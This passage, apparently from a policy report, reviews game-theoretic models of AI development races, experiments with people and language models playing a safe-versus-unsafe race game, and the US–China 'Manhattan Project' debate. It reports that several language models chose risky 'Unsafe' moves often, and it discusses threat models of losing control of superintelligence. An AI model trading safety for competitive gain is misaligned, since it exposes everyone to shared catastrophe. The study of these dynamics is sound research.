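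Most of these agreements also limited finished weapons, which are easier to count than ideas. Only two paused experiments. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and few companies had entered the field by then. The nuclear test moratorium lasted less than three years and stopped experiments that powerful laboratories on both sides badly wanted to run.

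## Models and experiments on AI races, 2013–2026

Since 2013, economists and AI researchers have built models of AI races in which the competitors know the danger, work out what their rivals will do and choose their best response. Richardson's arms race equations, by contrast, described people who did not stop to think. Each superpower feared the other's missiles, but in an AI race everyone, including the winner, may be in danger if the winner loses control of what it has built. The competitors therefore share an interest in going slowly, though the prize for finishing first may outweigh it.

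### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

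Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

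s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is enmity, because otherwise the follower would overtake it. If the gap is larger than e, the leader can take complete precautions and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The follower would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing and just under 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the follower would get 0.4 by losing and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With enmity of 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

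The more capable team wins in all these cases. The follower's pressure does not change who builds the AI, only how dangerous it is.

### More teams and more knowledge

A third team 0.1 behind the leader would cut the gap in this example from 0.3 to 0.1. With enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would double to 80 per cent. Extra teams tend to have this effect because they make it more likely that the second-placed team is close to the leader.

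Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, to average over all possible gaps between teams. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join.

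Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A small cut in safety then gives a team only a slightly better chance of winning, and it adds risk in cases where the team would have won anyway. If two teams know that they are almost level, a small cut can decide the race, so both keep cutting. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak.

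There are exceptions. When μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. When μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambles.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies that now publish test scores with each new model know much more about how they compare with their rivals.

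### When firms can change speed

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, representing progress in safety research or society's preparations. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

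The firms can race by both developing at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 15 per cent a year, a rival at full speed takes 5 points off this growth, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and if both pace, by 5 per cent. Racing therefore adds 5 points of growth, so both firms are better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is constant and greater than 5 per cent.

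If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up half of its own 15 per cent growth, or 7.5 points, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. The leader still gains from slowing down for a while if the yearly risk is above 7.5 per cent. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What can last |
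|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 7.5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 7.5% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

In general, let α be the growth a firm gains by developing at full speed, β the growth it loses when a rival does so, and g the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed. With constant risk, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both. If the threshold rose at 80 per cent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2 and 3 per cent.

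Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Below the lower cutoff, both prefer racing, so neither is trapped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, not the harm to everyone else. Verification would not slow such firms, because both want to race and each already knows that the other does. To slow them, a government would have to increase their own losses from a disaster or limit their speed directly.

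In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, pacing also requires the leader to keep to the threshold while the follower races to catch up, after which they advance together. In one of their examples, a leader that paces itself against a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. If safety research is already far behind, the leader races on even when the risk is high, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

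### Hidden progress

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not learn of an advance until months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay before a firm can see its rival's progress and respond. In their model, a firm that secretly speeds up during the delay can build a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out.

Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, suppose that the firms discount future profits at 12 per cent a year. The longest delay that still allows pacing is then almost seven years if the yearly risk is 6 per cent, but about 14 months if it is 5.2 per cent. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow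 their internal work.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals made a race more dangerous, but here it makes restraint easier. The results differ because each team in the Armstrong model sets its safety level once, so it learns only how hard it has to push. The firms here can change speed at any time, so they also learn whether a rival is still holding back. Each firm has a reason to hold back because its rival can respond if it doesn't.

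### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure how much faster companies race than they would under a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, a single company wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's chances of winning it.

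Delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. Gan calculates how much danger an extra month must remove before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the companies lose only the discount on their future profits, which he sets at 0.25 per cent a month. A company acting alone also loses part of its chance at the prize, worth another 2.5 per cent in his baseline. Because it causes only a third of the total danger, its delay removes only a third as much as a delay by the whole group. A racing company will therefore wait only if a month's delay by the whole group is worth at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

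Competition for the prize raises this figure, and so does the shared hazard, because each company counts only its own third of it. Gan removed these two effects one at a time.

| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
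| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 per cent share. The forces multiply each other, so the effect attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points if the companies still take only a third of the hazard into account, but by 27 points if they already take all of it into account.

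The common rule in this table is close to a halt. Companies would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on more capable models, and progress would continue mainly because their computing power doubles every six months. If they could delay by at most a year, the best common rule would give a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the contest looks so important partly because Gan attributes to it whatever the other forces cannot explain. He acknowledges this.

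The contest accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule if the danger is lower. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the contest's share is 44 per cent, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 per cent in the baseline. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push companies past the assumed pace even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, although they were not judging a full-speed takeoff. The contest may therefore matter much less than in his headline result.

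### One company's restraint, more companies and open source

In this model, if only one company adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, however, and with a smaller prize they might speed up to take advantage.

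In Gan's model, adding companies makes the race faster. Two companies would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, three would spend 50 per cent, and four or five would spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that the number of companies does not change the total hazard at a given pace. If each new company adds its own hazard, each company may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

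His most surprising result is that open source would, in an ideal case, slow companies to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it created.

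In practice, companies release their work late and keep some of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, as Szilard feared in 1939, but Gan's model leaves this out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so it also ignores people who might use published methods to do harm. Gan's result shows how shared knowledge changes incentives within a closed group of companies, but it offers little guidance on whether a company should publish its AI models today.

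Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies promised safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own pace. He then tested a much stronger requirement, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. In the model, the companies responded by moving all their remaining computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the companies also kept to a common pace.

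That verdict follows almost directly from Gan's setup, since nothing in the accord changes what a company gains by going faster. The model cannot show how well the audits would work, or whether an auditor might persuade a company to delay a dangerous system. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that firms can sometimes sustain restraint without outside enforcement. Their firms can respond when a rival speeds up, while Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole period. The disagreement resembles the difference between a one-time prisoner's dilemma and a repeated one.

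### People in an AI race game

Theorists have to assume how competitors behave, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people playing a race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The game comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), a theoretical study of safe and unsafe development. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

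In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

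The winner, but not the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

In a nine-round game under these rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, but if one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a single unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is still about 99 points. If both players always choose Unsafe at that maximum risk, each has an expected payoff of only about 7 points.

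From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' results on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted.

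The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it next. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, which gave the paper its title. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter.

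The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the evidence about imitation. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a lead did not make them more careful.

A simpler possible explanation than fear is that only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn extra points by choosing Unsafe at no risk. A real company that has fallen behind might reason similarly if it had little left to lose, but it would still be harmed by a disaster that hurt everyone. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused.

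### Language models in the same game

A month later, a group that included both of these researchers reported how language models play. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play against copies of themselves, with 60 players for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

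They responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published rates at each level.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

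Claude Opus 5's choices changed most with risk: it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Even when a model and people had similar averages, their reasons could differ. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4 nano's choices. People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did, for most models.

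Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five players for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest it should. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of players, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

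A player's position in the race had no consistent effect either. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, much like the human pattern. When the researchers told it to play a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). This may be because players who choose Unsafe more often tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4 nano behaved almost the same in every position. The assigned character mattered far more than position. Switching from the most cautious character to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

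Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven. Several of those were small, inexpensive versions, so their choices are weak evidence of how the most capable models would play.

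Still, the rate of unsafe choices in these experiments ranged from about one in six to more than four in five, even though every player had the same incentives. Incentives alone do not determine how a competitor will behave, so a model of a race that includes only incentives can easily be wrong about particular companies or governments.

### Assumptions that could change the results

The pressure to race depends on how much better it is to come first than second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with no enmity take complete precautions. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates cuts the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 8 per cent and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months. Much of the pressure would disappear if customers could easily switch to a later, better product, or if rivals agreed to share the gains.

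*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges this assumption for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even a selfish competitor may do better by holding back. None of these models can show how large the prize would actually be.

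Another assumption is that precautions slow development. If safety work also made AI more reliable and easier to sell, a company might do more of it to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' μ captures part of this, since a team gains less by cutting corners when μ is higher. With two teams that know each other's capability and have enmity of 1, raising μ from 2 to 10 lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 10 per cent.

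The case for slowing down also depends on safety improving with time. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and in Gan's baseline safety knowledge grows every month. But researchers might learn how to control advanced AI mainly by building and studying it. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the companies' exposure to danger, and they would not slow down even under a common rule.

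In all three models a catastrophe hurts everyone, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. In the experiments a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so they cannot show whether people would hold back to avoid a common disaster. The theorists also assume that competitors agree on how large the danger is. In the two-firm example above, a firm that put the yearly risk at 2 per cent would race even if its rival put it at 20 per cent and offered to slow down.

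## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI and the dispute over a US–China race, 2024–2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises the US Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", so that American suppliers would fill orders for it before lower-priority ones. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

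The commission offered no specific investment strategy, Anna Tong reported in Reuters' *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The introduction to the commission's report lists AI with computer chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries China hopes to dominate. This is evidence of an ambitious industrial policy, but not of a Chinese project to build AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, called the evidence "threadbare".

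### What the government set up

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories that grew out of the bomb project, adopted the comparison. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on 28 February 2025. He was speaking at a one-day event, co-hosted by OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 government scientists tried out AI models (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). At Los Alamos, he said it would be "equally harrowing" to come second in AI (Los Alamos Daily Post, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*).

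On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order says America is in a race for technological dominance but names no rival. It told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform, so that AI could help with research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. The order does not mention AGI, and its funding depended on Congress.

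By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The latest large awards totaled $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The department also claims billions of dollars in partnerships with companies and other outside groups. But the mission's director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). He also disputed reports that his office had diverted other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

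The government had therefore given the Manhattan name to a programme for using AI in science, whereas the commission had asked for a publicly funded effort to build AGI. Private companies were already trying to build AGI with investors' money.

### Why a lead might matter

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a policy paper that makes a detailed case for staying ahead of China. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company fears that AI could replace those people. It also warns of military consequences. In April it had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure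 before anyone had repaired the flaws.

Charles Ferguson (2026) makes a narrower military argument in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. He writes that only AI can react quickly enough to stop an attack by 10,000 AI-guided drones, so a country without AI could not defend itself. These are reasons to fear coming second even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked safety to the US lead over China. If the two countries were level, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making American systems safe. The United States would still be 18 months ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in a widely read June 2024 essay that the country could "cash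 in" part of its lead in this way.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a larger lead leaves more room for safety. With enmity of 0.5, widening the gap between the leader and its closest rival from 0.3 to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 40 to 20 per cent.

A country can widen its lead over a rival by going faster or by slowing the rival down. Amodei pointed out that going faster leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei did not expect the controls to stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they could stop one from getting a million. He admitted that the whole approach "may be futile".

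The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares how much safety rules and chip sales would shorten the American lead. It estimates that America has about ten times China's total computing power, which is worth one to two years, and that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If equal multiples of computing power are always worth equal amounts of time, a 2 per cent increase would shorten the lead by three to six days. The post cites projections that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which on the same assumption would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. These estimates are rough, and the rules mostly require companies to test their models and disclose what they find, which would set them back far less than a six-month delay.

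### Could anyone spend the lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A six-month pause might have erased most or all of that lead, which is one reason the company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But the lead could shrink by less than the length of the pause. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they depend on it heavily, an American pause would leave them with less to copy.

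A bigger difficulty is that an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A firm that paused for six months because China was two years behind would lose ground to its competitors at home. Amodei answered that a single law could bind all the American companies. But in March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. An order in June asked companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

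Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a related objection to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that he assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. A lead over China makes caution less risky for the United States, but it doesn't give any company a reason to slow down while its American competitors carry on.

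### What a race could provoke

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They also expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

Rendall and colleagues argue that war could break out without anyone planning an attack. Missiles and aircraft can be counted, but AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. They are less certain that a government would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI project, because leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

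AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) starts from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes a race attractive. It argues that the larger the expected advantage, the worse three dangers become. If Chinese leaders share this belief, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. If the project survived, its managers would have to work out in a hurry how to control the superintelligence. If they succeeded, a small group of Americans would command something more powerful than the country's own army, courts and Congress.

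The article concludes that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. It adds that imperfect verification would be enough, because the danger of racing makes both sides more eager to avoid it. This is true in the stag hunt table if mutual racing becomes almost as bad for A as being the only one to hold back. For example, if the payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1.2, A needs only a one-in-six chance that B will hold back, instead of one-half, to justify holding back itself.

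Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be far worse than a shared disaster will not accept that condition. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Officials who felt that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. Much of the dispute over racing therefore depends on how bad people think Chinese dominance would be compared with AI that nobody controls, and better verification cannot settle that question.

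Niall Ferguson thinks the danger of a Chinese attack is close. He compares the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and suspects that China may act before the United States can use its advantage. The obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties there and dare the Americans to resist. On this view, export controls make Taiwan more valuable to China because they deny China chips from elsewhere.

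His comparison also gives some reason for calm, since the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb rather than attacking. But Stalin had no equivalent of Taiwan, which is close to China and makes most of the advanced chips that China lacks.

Anthropic expects talks with China about safety to go best while the United States has a large lead. The Cold War offers little support for this, because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the Americans had the bomb. Ferguson notes that the two countries did not agree to limit their long-range weapons until the 1970s, after the Soviets had caught up. He believes China has more reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

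Charles Ferguson thinks a pause or a treaty would be unwise because governments can easily hide software and training data. AI Frontiers replies that a superintelligence project would need so much electricity and equipment that intelligence agencies would notice it. Both could be right, since a data centre is much harder to hide than the programs running in it.

### Are both countries running the same race?

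China's published plans do not describe a race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI and aims to spread AI through existing industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning agency has compared the technology with steam engines and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which, according to the article, a serious state project would require.

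The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

China also has far fewer advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by using American chips in South-East Asian data centres and smuggling others into China. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter controls, but leading Chinese laboratories have also named the shortage of computing power as a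 main constraint on their progress.

The shortage also makes Chinese intentions harder to judge. A government without enough chips would probably emphasise practical applications whether or not it wanted superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind the American ones, catching up in chip-making over about ten years, and meanwhile putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do. China may have chosen this strategy because its leaders doubt that superintelligence is near, or because export controls left them no better option. If the controls are the main reason, lifting them could start a race to superintelligence, which sceptics say is not happening now.

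Anthropic replies to the sceptics that China is competing hard, whatever it calls the goal. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the army is buying commercial AI systems to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese laboratories have also begun to withhold their best models. This is good evidence of military and commercial rivalry, but weaker evidence that China has a state programme to reach superintelligence first. The case for an American crash programme depends on China having such a programme.

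American policy does not consistently look like a race to superintelligence either. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Selling chips to China can count as a success under that definition, because it makes the race a contest for market share.

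### Who promoted the race story

Transformer mainly accuses technology companies of spreading the idea of a race because it served their interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". According to a New Yorker report cited in the article, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

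Rendall and colleagues agree that the race story comes largely from American companies. They rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with the Transformer article's author on the academic paper, so their finding is not independent. The article discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

A company can profit from a warning that is true. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and exaggerated the missile gap, but the CIA also overestimated Soviet missiles, even though it wasn't trying to buy any. Companies have also used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to ask for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Self-interest helps explain each company's recommendations,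 but judging whether the threat is real requires evidence about China.

Talk of a US–China race could also become self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the new American AI plan, which began by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

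### How well the Manhattan comparison fits

The bomb project had one main builder, the US government, and Truman could halt the atomic bombing with an order. Niall Ferguson sees two AI races, one between the superpowers and another between about five companies, though he says there could be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen. To slow the whole field, a president would need legal power over every leading American company and some understanding with China. Merging the companies into a single national project would make the American side easier to direct, but it would also put all of that power in a few hands, which is one of the dangers AI Frontiers describes.

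AI development is less secret than atomic research was in the 1940s. Compton had to guess at German progress from that of the American project, but AI companies sell their models, and a rival can test one on the day it comes out. That should make it easier to avoid an error as large as the mistaken belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb. But rivals can't test models that companies use only internally, so a foreign government might see a huge data centre and still have to guess what the AI inside could do.

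Private investors also pay for most of the work. AI Frontiers puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money. In 2025 investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a single American data centre venture. Ferguson cites forecasts that a few large companies will spend up to $9 trillion over five years, which would require revenue of about $2.7 trillion a year to earn a 10 per cent return. Investors could stop the build-out by losing confidence, a risk the wartime project did not face. But peace with China would not remove their reason to continue, because they hope to profit.

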